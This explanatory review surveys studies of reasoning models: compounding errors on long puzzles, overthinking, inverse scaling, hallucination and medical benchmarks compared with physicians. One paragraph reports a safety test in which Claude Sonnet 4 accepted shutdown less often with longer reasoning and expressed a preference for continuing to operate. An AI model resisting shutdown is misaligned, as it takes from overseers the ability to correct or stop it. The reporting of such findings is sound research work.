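| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.1% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | less than 0.1% | 2% | 66% |

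Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of solving the puzzle. A model that makes one error per hundred moves would therefore solve more than half of six-disc puzzles but almost no nine-disc puzzles. On a graph of accuracy against the number of discs, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's error rate per move hasn't changed.

The formula does not fit the Apple results exactly. At a constant error rate, a model that solved 95% of five-disc puzzles would also solve about 66% of eight-disc puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy had collapsed by eight discs. The positions of the errors do not fit either. The model sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with 12. On an 11-move River Crossing problem, accumulated errors alone would bring a model's success rate below 10% only if it got about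 one step in five wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of the accumulation argument, in which the errors come from choosing tokens at random. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding, which removes the randomness by always choosing the most probable token. Accuracy still collapsed, and on the Tower of Hanoi it collapsed one disc earlier than with random sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but the most probable token can also be wrong, and those errors can accumulate too.

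### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

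They first gave open models one word per turn and told them to answer directly. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, lost track of the total within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

Accuracy collapsed at least partly because the model's earlier mistakes made further ones more likely. The growing length of the conversation might also have made the task harder. To separate the two effects, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as that share rose, which length alone would not explain.

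The researchers use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its history already contains them. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a record full of mistakes, the likely continuation is another mistake. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length, but they still did worse as the errors in the history increased.

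Reasoning removed the effect. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 however many earlier answers in the history were wrong, even when all of them were. Reinforcement learning could be the cause, because it rewards success at the task over a likely continuation. The model may also work on each turn afresh because the system deletes the traces from earlier turns. The traces did not refer back to previous answers, and removing the history also helped standard models.

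The researchers then measured how many words a model could process in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. When they answered directly, even the largest standard models could not manage more than six. *Think Fast* (2026) reports a similar limit for newer models, which without written reasoning could reliably follow a chain of only five or six linked steps. Reasoning models did far better:

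| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about 99.95%. That difference would be too small to notice on a short test, but it made GPT-5's limit five times Claude 4 Sonnet's.

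Adding numbers is easier to divide up than most long tasks, because a model can total separate groups and combine them later. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, each move depends on the position left by the previous one. Sinha and colleagues therefore regard success on their addition task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their results are still evidence against the idea that reasoning models cannot carry out hundreds of exact steps.

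### A curve with two parameters

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) found that the constant error rate did not fit its data well and proposed a formula to replace it. The formula covers repetitive tasks in which each step depends on only a few earlier tokens. When a model adds two long numbers, for example, it needs only one digit from each number and the carry at each step.

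One proposed explanation is that when attention looks up the tokens it needs, it also picks up a little from irrelevant ones. The resulting errors are tiny, but they grow as the text gets longer. Because the text repeats the same few kinds of token, the errors tend to push in the same direction instead of cancelling out. The model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold.

If c is the length of the task, the predicted accuracy a is

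a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function, both standard functions in statistics. The parameter r is a noise rate, which measures how quickly errors build up relative to the threshold. The parameter q is the number of independent directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, and is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Both depend on the model and the prompt.

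When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). This invented example compares it with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% accuracy at 100 steps:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Two-parameter curve (q = 2, r = 0.000144) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | more than 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

The two-parameter curve stays close to 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly. That shape is closer to the Apple study's results, which were nearly perfect on five discs and included very few successes on eight.

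Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write the first c moves for ten discs. The discs had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution would not help, and the prompt explained how to find which disc to move. The rule is to write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves.

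Accuracy still collapsed along the predicted curve as c increased. Since the model had an explicit rule, the researchers concluded that a build-up of small errors, not a failure of reasoning, caused the collapse.

The formula failed completely only for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, so no single pair of parameters could describe its accuracy. When they made it follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure and avoided the word "addition" in the prompt, its accuracy fitted the curve. The formula also overestimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists.

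The formula's good fit does not prove that attention causes the errors, because a version in which the errors are unrelated to one another fitted about as well. The researchers preferred theirs because its values of q were easier to interpret. A multiplication experiment supports the attention explanation more directly. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and every digit was labelled with its place. This should make the right digit easier to look up. Flash became more accurate, and was also more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

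### Why some steps are much harder than others

A smooth curve still treats the steps of a task as roughly alike. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) measured the error rate at each step separately. They gave models the best strategy and the current position, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. They found that the steps were roughly alike in the Tower of Hanoi but not in Checker Jumping.

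On Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step. Voting can easily remove errors at this rate. If a model is wrong in 8% of independent attempts, most of nine attempts will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. According to Pushkin and Abbé, another team had already used single steps and voting to solve very large Hanoi puzzles, in a paper whose title refers to a million steps without an error.

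This also helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time. Their method divided up the output but didn't catch mistakes before the next prompt built on them.

On Checker Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors at most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few particular steps wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, had the same problem with 15. Voting cannot help with these steps, because most of the votes are for the wrong answer.

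The model usually chose a correct move but then made a simple mistake in copying the new position, leaving out or adding a checker in a long row of the same colour. On the Tower of Hanoi, where every disc has its own number, o4-mini's errors came mainly from choosing the wrong move, even though it had the strategy. Different models also had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty depended on the model as well as the puzzle.

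Pushkin and Abbé found that a model often got a hard step right if it reached that step in the middle of a longer sequence. Their method first asks for a single step several times. If the answers disagree, the model writes out eight steps from the current position and from recent ones, and the method combines the predictions by voting. On puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves, o4-mini solved 76% of the problems this way and none by taking one step at a time. However, the method used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 460,000 for single steps.

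### Do newer models still collapse?

Newer models still lose accuracy sharply once a puzzle passes a certain size. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine adjustable puzzles, such as Sudoku, graph colouring and Rubik's Cube. On each puzzle, accuracy started high and then dropped suddenly as the puzzle got harder, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and doing well on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

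A model that follows the right algorithm but occasionally slips would be expected to show a sudden drop in accuracy. As the researchers note in their own paper, when each step has a fixed chance of being correct, success on the Tower of Hanoi collapses as the number of discs grows. The drop therefore does not justify their inference that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, which was based on the assumption that a model using a real algorithm would get worse gradually.

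The collapse itself has held up better than the claim that it reveals a fundamental barrier. The puzzle size at which accuracy collapses depends on the model and has risen with newer ones. In the Apple study, the accuracy of both kinds of model had collapsed on Blocks World by about 30 blocks. Within a year, Gemini 3 Pro was solving some Blocksworld problems with more than 100 goal blocks. The starting arrangements and prompts were different, so the comparison is approximate, but those differences probably don't explain such a large increase.

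## When did more thinking fail to help, or make answers worse?

Models could also waste reasoning on easy problems, as they did on Apple's smallest puzzles. Other researchers found similar waste in ordinary arithmetic, and a few found tasks on which models made more mistakes when they reasoned for longer.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models to add 2 and 3. The reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as the standard models to give the same answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, reached the answer after 39 tokens and then wrote another 862. It gave 13 solutions in all, checking the sum by subtraction, in binary and in Roman numerals.

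The researchers called this overthinking. They measured it on three sets of mathematics problems, from elementary-school questions (ASDIV) to competition problems (MATH-500). These are their results for DeepSeek-R1 and a standard model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Llama accuracy (%) | R1 accuracy (%) | Llama tokens per answer | R1 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 95.6 | 97.1 | 166 | 845 |
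| GSM8K | 92.6 | 96.4 | 220 | 1,056 |
| MATH-500 | 75.4 | 96.4 | 553 | 2,704 |

R1 wrote about five times as much as Llama on every test. It scored 21 percentage points higher on the competition problems but only 1.5 points higher on the elementary ones.

In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct. The second solution often checked the first by repeating its method. R1 gave more solutions to the easier MATH-500 problems (4.6 on average) than to the harder ones (3.9), although its responses to the harder problems were longer overall.

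Counting everything after the first correct answer as waste relies on hindsight, because the model has no answer key and checking is sometimes worthwhile. Chen and colleagues got a better idea of how much text was unnecessary by training QwQ to prefer short correct responses to long ones. When the preferred examples ended at the first correct solution, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When the examples kept a second correct solution as a check, accuracy was 92.8% and the average response shrank from 2,408 tokens to 1,331. On the 2024 AIME, the same training nearly halved the length and lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem, which is too small to show whether the hard questions had needed the extra text.

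Overthinking is still common in open models. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tracked accuracy along the reasoning traces of six open models and found that 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy had peaked. By the end of the trace, accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the peak, depending on the model. Some of that drop may be a statistical effect, since the highest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.

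Users of commercial models can limit the effort themselves, because, as *Exstill* (2026) notes, every provider now offers it as a setting.

### Giving up on a good idea too soon

Several of the same researchers, at the Chinese company Tencent, also described an opposite fault in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They called a model's habit of dropping a promising approach before finishing it "underthinking". In one response, QwQ first recognised that two equations resembled those of ellipses, which could have led to the answer. It dropped that idea after 411 tokens, went through 24 more lines of thought and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

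A model might also switch often because it doesn't understand the problem and none of its ideas would work. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers gave two other models the correct answer and each abandoned line of thought, and asked whether that line could lead to the answer. They counted a line as correct if either model reported full confidence that it could. By this measure, more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct line of thought.

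That figure is probably too high. In a validation test, the method wrongly approved about 18% of incorrect ideas. If these errors were independent, a response with six incorrect ideas and no correct ones would have a 70% chance of getting at least one approved, and many wrong responses contained more than six.

Wang and colleagues got firmer evidence by intervening directly. They cut the odds of QwQ choosing words such as "alternatively" to about a twentieth of their original value for the first 600 tokens of each line of thought. QwQ's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, and its pass@16 rose from 62.7% to 74.0%. QwQ had therefore been abandoning some ideas that would have worked.

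The same change helped DeepSeek-R1 much less. R1 used fewer than half as many switching words, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Prompting R1 to complete every idea did not help. Most of its switching was probably a sign of difficulty rather than the cause of its mistakes.

A model can think too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones, and a change that improves its score on a test for one fault may make the other worse. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) therefore combines accuracy on hard questions with a score on easy ones that is reduced for unnecessary thinking. GPT-4o, a standard model, got 95.3% of the easy questions right and 9.8% of the hard ones, for a combined score of 17.8 out of 100. Magistral Small, an open reasoning model, scored lower, at 11.2.

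### Do long traces cause wrong answers?

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones. Hard questions lead to both longer traces and more mistakes, so this gap could appear even if longer reasoning doesn't cause mistakes.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy question and 100 at a hard one. It gets the easy question right 90% of the time and the hard one 30% of the time, whatever the length of its trace:

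| | Short traces | Correct | Long traces | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Hard question | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| Both together | 100 | 78 | 100 | 42 |

Overall, short traces are right 78% of the time and long ones only 42%, even though length makes no difference to either question.

Several published results could have this explanation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested whether models could work out what people in a story believe, found that errors clustered among very long responses, most of all on the hardest benchmark. *LongReasonArena* (2025) found that correct traces were longer for tasks that required more steps, and that wrong traces were longer still. In that study, GPT-5 counted an average of about one harmful change of mind per failed QwQ trace, compared with 0.2 per successful one.

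Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Wang and colleagues ran a model many times on each question and kept the shortest response. With 16 responses to each 2024 AIME problem, this raised R1's accuracy from 73.8% to 83.2%, while choosing the most common answer raised it to 79.7%. Shorter answers to the same problem were therefore more often correct.

Even so, a long trace may be a symptom of an early mistake rather than its cause. The model may run into a contradiction and write much more while trying to resolve it, and cutting the trace short would not repair the mistake. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compared traces for the same question. On questions the model could solve only some of the time, accuracy was highest at or just below the average length of a correct answer, and much shorter and much longer traces did worse. Length made little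 difference on easy questions or on ones the model could not solve.

The most direct test is to vary the amount of thinking on the same questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) did this with R1-32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, on GPQA Diamond. Accuracy rose from 41.4% with a budget of 2,000 tokens to 55.6% with 10,000, then fell to 53.1% with 16,000. At the largest budget, answers changed from right to wrong almost three times as often as from wrong to right. However, the decline amounts to about five of the 198 questions, and the earlier gain was almost six times as large.

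### Tasks where longer reasoning lowered accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning would make models less accurate. In the controlled experiments, they asked models for different amounts of reasoning, though the amount requested only loosely determined the actual length. In the natural experiments, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length.

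One task was to count two objects. A prompt might state that the user has an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant statements about probability, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning traces got longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. In their traces, the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. Sometimes they considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

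OpenAI's o3 was steadier on this task, though it also wrote shorter traces. It had more trouble when a trivial question looked like a famous puzzle. One question mentioned a 50.7% chance that two people "in a room" share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. The models often recognised the birthday paradox and applied its mathematics instead of answering 1. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

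Another task asked models to predict students' grades from real data on their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which seemed plausible but predicted little. Giving the models a few examples of students with known grades largely corrected this.

The researchers also used logic puzzles that involve working out from clues, for example, who lives in which house. In the natural experiments, longer answers were less accurate for all three of the models they examined closely. In the shortest traces, the model worked through the clues in order, while in the longest it tested many arrangements and kept doubting its earlier deductions. In the controlled experiments, only R1 clearly got worse with more thinking. Claude Opus 4 got better, then worse, then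 better again, and o3 improved on the largest puzzles. This difference suggests that length was often a symptom of an attempt going badly on these puzzles. Length looks more like a cause of Opus 4's counting errors, which also increased when the researchers asked for more thinking.

Gema and colleagues also ran 15 safety tests, most of which showed little or no consistent change with more reasoning. They focused on one with a clear trend, which asked models whether they minded being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. In its longer traces, Sonnet expressed a preference for continuing to operate but often questioned whether that preference was real.

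These tasks show that more reasoning can make answers worse, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. On existing arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. More recent models also still benefit from extra reasoning on some kinds of question, such as elementary questions about text and symbols, where *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit.

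### False statements about people

Longer reasoning can catch a calculation error, because the model can redo the steps. It helps less with a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthplace. The model can't work this out by reasoning, and checking a guess against the same faulty memory may only repeat the error.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* gave results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people with publicly known answers. It reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is how often the model made something up. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the figures, which appear in the first two columns of numbers below:

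| Model | Correct (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Neither (%) | Share of answers that were false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |

The last two columns are calculated assuming that both of OpenAI's figures are percentages of all the questions. The card is unclear on this, but the figures add up to less than 100%, which fits a model sometimes declining to answer.

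o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims, both true and false, and added that it needed more research to understand why. The calculated columns support part of this explanation. o3 answered 92% of the questions, compared with o1's 63%. If a quarter of o3's answers had been false, as with o1, its hallucination rate would have been about 23%. The other 10 percentage points of its actual rate came from being wrong more often when it answered. Even that may not mean that o3 knew less, since the extra questions it attempted were probably harder.

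OpenAI explained o4-mini's hallucinations by saying that smaller models know less about the world and so hallucinate more, a statement Willison also quotes. This fits the results, since o4-mini was less accurate than o1 even though it answered more questions.

Training with verifiable rewards could encourage guessing. Under DeepSeek's scheme for mathematics, a wrong answer and saying "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess can only help. OpenAI has not published o3's rewards, so this is only a possible cause. It is also hard to tell how much later models have improved on PersonQA, because other researchers cannot repeat the test without its questions. Willison noted that OpenAI appeared to have shared no further details about it.

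### Questions with a missing premise

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out essential information. For instance, if pens cost £2 each, nobody can work out how much Maria spent on pens without knowing how many she bought. A good reply would point out that this number is missing and ask for it.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested models on questions that lacked information needed to answer them. Reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens on these as on complete questions, where they already tended to overthink, and the extra text did not help them identify the problem. Standard models gave shorter replies and were quicker to point out that information was missing.

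The reasoning models often identified the gap early in their traces, but then kept returning to the question and guessing at what the user might have meant. The failure was therefore in deciding when to stop. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes overthinking in general as partly a failure to end the reasoning at the right point.

Training may again be part of the reason. A program can reward a final answer only if the problem has one, so a model trained mainly on problems with final answers gets little practice at rejecting a question. o1-preview had shown a similar weakness with impossible planning problems.

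Related mistakes were still common enough in 2026 for people to share them online. Kelly and colleagues collected popular posts about elementary errors by new models, and questions with a false premise were one of the five main groups. These questions contain a wrong assumption instead of leaving something out, but in both cases the right response is to challenge the question.

### Right once, but not every time

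Most of the scores so far give a model credit for each correct answer, even if it would get the same question wrong on the next try. Someone who relies on a model for a routine job needs it to be right every time. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row.

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this kind of consistency. It has 544 prompts, arranged in groups of four close variants of the same task. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

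The evaluation covered 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on every version of a task, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet each of the five solved every group of tasks when given four tries and credit for any success, so they were able to do the tasks but not consistently. For the least consistent model, the gap between the strict and lenient scores was 80 percentage points.

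The benchmark probably exaggerates how often models fail on simple questions in general. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong in four tries in May or June 2026. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. They describe the tasks as ones most people can complete, which is a lower standard than they set for the models. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the questions over the previous six months.

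Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved perception far less than it improved work with text and symbols. This is probably because the written steps depend on what the model has already taken from the image. If it has misread the image, careful reasoning will still lead to a wrong answer.

Other recent tests found the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that people solve by looking, and traced 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from wrong inferences about things the picture did not directly show, such as a person's intention. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), counting was the hardest of the basic visual skills. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions in all three runs.

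Looking at an image again does not always help either. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of interactive visual puzzles, models moved objects on a screen and could see the result of each action. Misreading the image caused 57.1% of all failures, and models misread even the results of their own moves. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, compared with 153 for Gemini 4 Argon, and most of the difference came from Astra making fewer perception errors.

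## How did the first models do on professional work?

Most early studies of reasoning models on professional questions reported only scores. A high score doesn't show that a model would outperform trained professionals on the same cases, or that patients and customers benefit when professionals use it. Fewer studies compared the models with professionals, and the studies of real patients came later and mostly tested standard models.

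### A survey of 27 kinds of task

Soon after o1-preview's release, Zhong, Liu and colleagues tested it on 27 kinds of task, including chip design, radiology, art education, investing and translation from Cherokee (*Evaluation of OpenAI o1*, 2024). They concluded that the model often performed at or above human level and called this significant progress towards artificial general intelligence.

One of the main results was that o1-preview solved 10 of 12 competitive programming problems, a success rate of 83.3%. The problems came from three contests on LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and the model passed a problem if any of its three tries succeeded. With so few problems, a standard calculation puts the true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%. LeetCode rated both of the problems it failed as hard. On one of them, the model first wrote a correct program that ran too slowly,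 then broke it while trying to speed it up.

The radiology test used ten Chinese reports, drawn at random from a collection of 317,339. Each model read the description of a scan and wrote a diagnosis, and the researchers measured how much of its wording matched the doctor's. The scores for matching single words were 0.302 for o1-preview and 0.300 for GPT-4 Turbo. o1-preview came fourth of six models for matching pairs of adjacent words. Neither score measures whether the diagnosis is medically correct. In one example, o1-preview left out a shrinking breast mass and gallstones, both of which were in the doctor's summary.

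The researchers tested Cherokee translation with five sentences. The model translated "Roosters crow at dawn" as "The chickens are going to their coop because of the foxes", and explained the supposed grammar word by word without expressing doubt. The investing test included textbook questions, such as how autocorrelation helps in forecasting markets, but a good answer to that kind of question is not evidence that a model can invest well.

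The way cases were selected also limits what these small tests can show. The ten radiology reports were a random sample, so they give a rough idea of how the model would do on others from the same hospital. Cases that researchers choose themselves may be unusually easy or clear, and no calculation can correct for that. Zhong and colleagues ranked o1-preview against graduate students or early-career professionals, but they had little basis for doing so, because they curated the test material for each field and compared the model's answers mainly with reference answers. Testing more fields doesn't help either, since a few good answers in geology are very little evidence of how the model would do in medicine.

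### Medical test scores

Medicine has much larger tests. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine*, assembled 37 sets of medical data and compared o1-preview with GPT-4 and three other standard models. Across 19 of the sets, o1-preview averaged 74.3% and GPT-4 averaged 68.1%. The gains varied widely with the task:

| Test | GPT-4 (%) | o1-preview (%) |
|---|---|---|
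| Quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 83.5 | 91.2 |
| Quiz questions from *The Lancet* | 76.0 | 81.5 |
| Medical calculations | 25.5 | 34.9 |
| Predicting which emergency patients are critical | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Simulated consultations based on medical exam questions | 30.4 | 45.5 |
| Simulated consultations based on NEJM cases | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The scores in the two NEJM rows differ greatly. A quiz question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, while in a simulated consultation the model has to gather the facts itself before it can make a diagnosis. The consultation cases may also have been harder, but o1-preview's 91% on the quiz clearly did not mean that it could handle a consultation.

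o1-preview's better reasoning did little to stop it from inventing facts. Xie and colleagues used an automatic measure that scores how well the source material supports a piece of text, from 0 to 100. On medical summaries, o1-preview scored 20.3 and GPT-4 scored 21.6. Across all three kinds of writing tested, o1-preview was ahead by only 0.7 points on average. The score is an estimate rather than a doctor's count of false statements, so it cannot show how dangerous the errors were.

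Results across languages were also uneven. On medical questions in six languages, o1-preview averaged 85.2% and GPT-4 averaged 75.7%, with the largest gain in Chinese. But in simulated hospital consultations in Chinese, the two models scored about the same. On medical examinations, o1-preview scored 43.4% and GPT-4 scored 45.0%. On treatment planning, they scored 39.9% and 38.2%. o1-preview also sometimes mixed languages in its replies, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero later did.

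The wording of the prompt still mattered. Asking o1-preview to reason step by step raised its average on five sets of questions by about 3 points, even though it already reasoned before answering. Adding a method that makes a model reflect on and revise its answer lowered o1-preview's accuracy on the *Lancet* questions from 85.5% to 61.0%.

o1-preview was the only model to clearly pass a British specialist exam in diabetes and endocrinology, according to *Poor Performance of Large Language Models*. The pass mark is a standard set for doctors, but the exam tests only part of their work.

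### How o1 compared with physicians

The most detailed early comparison with doctors appeared in December 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). The journal *Science* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), without the word "superhuman". Five of its six experiments gave o1-preview written cases. These are the published results for four of them:

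| Cases | Measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 difficult cases from NEJM | Exact or very close diagnosis in the model's list | 88.6% | 72.9% | – |
| 20 teaching cases, each in four stages | Perfect score for explaining the reasoning | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (fully trained), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| 5 cases about managing a patient's care | Median score | 89% | 42% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4's help |
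| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median score | 97% | 92% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4's help |

Researchers have used cases from the New England Journal of Medicine to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. Two physicians rated each of o1-preview's lists of possible diagnoses from 0 to 5, based on how close it came to the correct one. Across 143 cases, the list included the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. On 101 of these cases, o1-preview did better than physicians in an earlier study. Memory of published cases probably explained little of this, since accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before the model's training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

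The score for the teaching cases measures how well someone documents their reasoning. o1-preview's near-perfect result therefore shows that it wrote thorough explanations, not that it got more diagnoses right. On the same cases, the researchers checked whether the model's first list of possible diagnoses included the "cannot-miss" ones, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must consider. o1-preview typically included 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or either group of physicians.

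The gap in median scores was largest on the five management cases. The physicians' scores there came from an earlier randomised trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which 92 practising physicians answered the questions with or without GPT-4. Nobody graded their answers alongside o1-preview's, so differences between graders could have affected the gap. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the 55-point difference cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. A scoring guide that gives points for each relevant step may also favour a model, which can list more steps than a busy doctor would write down.

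On the six unpublished cases, o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 could easily have been due to chance, and its lead of about 20 points over physicians narrowly missed statistical significance. A fifth experiment asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test result. o1-preview was modestly better than GPT-4 overall, but clearly better only in a case about heart disease. The estimates of the 553 doctors, nurses and physician assistants who had answered the same questions varied far more than either model's. These results don't fully support the published abstract's claim that o1-preview outperformed physicians in all the experiments.

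A good model may do little to help the person using it. On the six unpublished cases, GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, but physicians who could consult it scored only two points more than those who could not.

The sixth experiment was more realistic. Brodeur and colleagues took the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and did not tidy up the text. They asked the full o1, GPT-4o and two experienced physicians for possible diagnoses at three stages of each patient's care. Two other physicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always replied that they couldn't tell. This table gives the number of patients for whom each list contained the exact or a very close diagnosis, calculated from the published percentages:

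| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment on arrival | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

This is the study's best evidence that o1 could match or beat doctors at diagnosis, because the same raters judged everyone's answers on the same patients. The model's lead was greatest when the least information was available, and by the time patients were admitted it was only two patients ahead of the better physician. But two physicians at one hospital are too few to represent the profession, and the raters gave the same score to only 54% of the lists they both read.

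### From written cases to patients

Even an unedited hospital record contains only what someone has already noticed, asked about and written down. A doctor seeing a patient has to decide what to ask, and can see and hear how ill the person is. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledged that o1 worked only with text, and that cases prepared by clinicians may exaggerate how well a model would do with messier information. They pointed out that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent the case is, what to do immediately and where to send the patient. They described the emergency experiment as a proof of concept and called for trials in real care.

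A chatbot may help people much more with diagnosis than with judging how urgently a patient needs care. Okaz's *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي* reports a randomised study of 2,400 adults in China with no medical training. They answered questions about hypothetical patients with breathing problems. People using a chatbot built on GPT-4o got 81.2% of the diagnosis questions right, compared with 54.5% for people using an ordinary web search. On the urgency questions, the figures were 53.4% and 47.1%.

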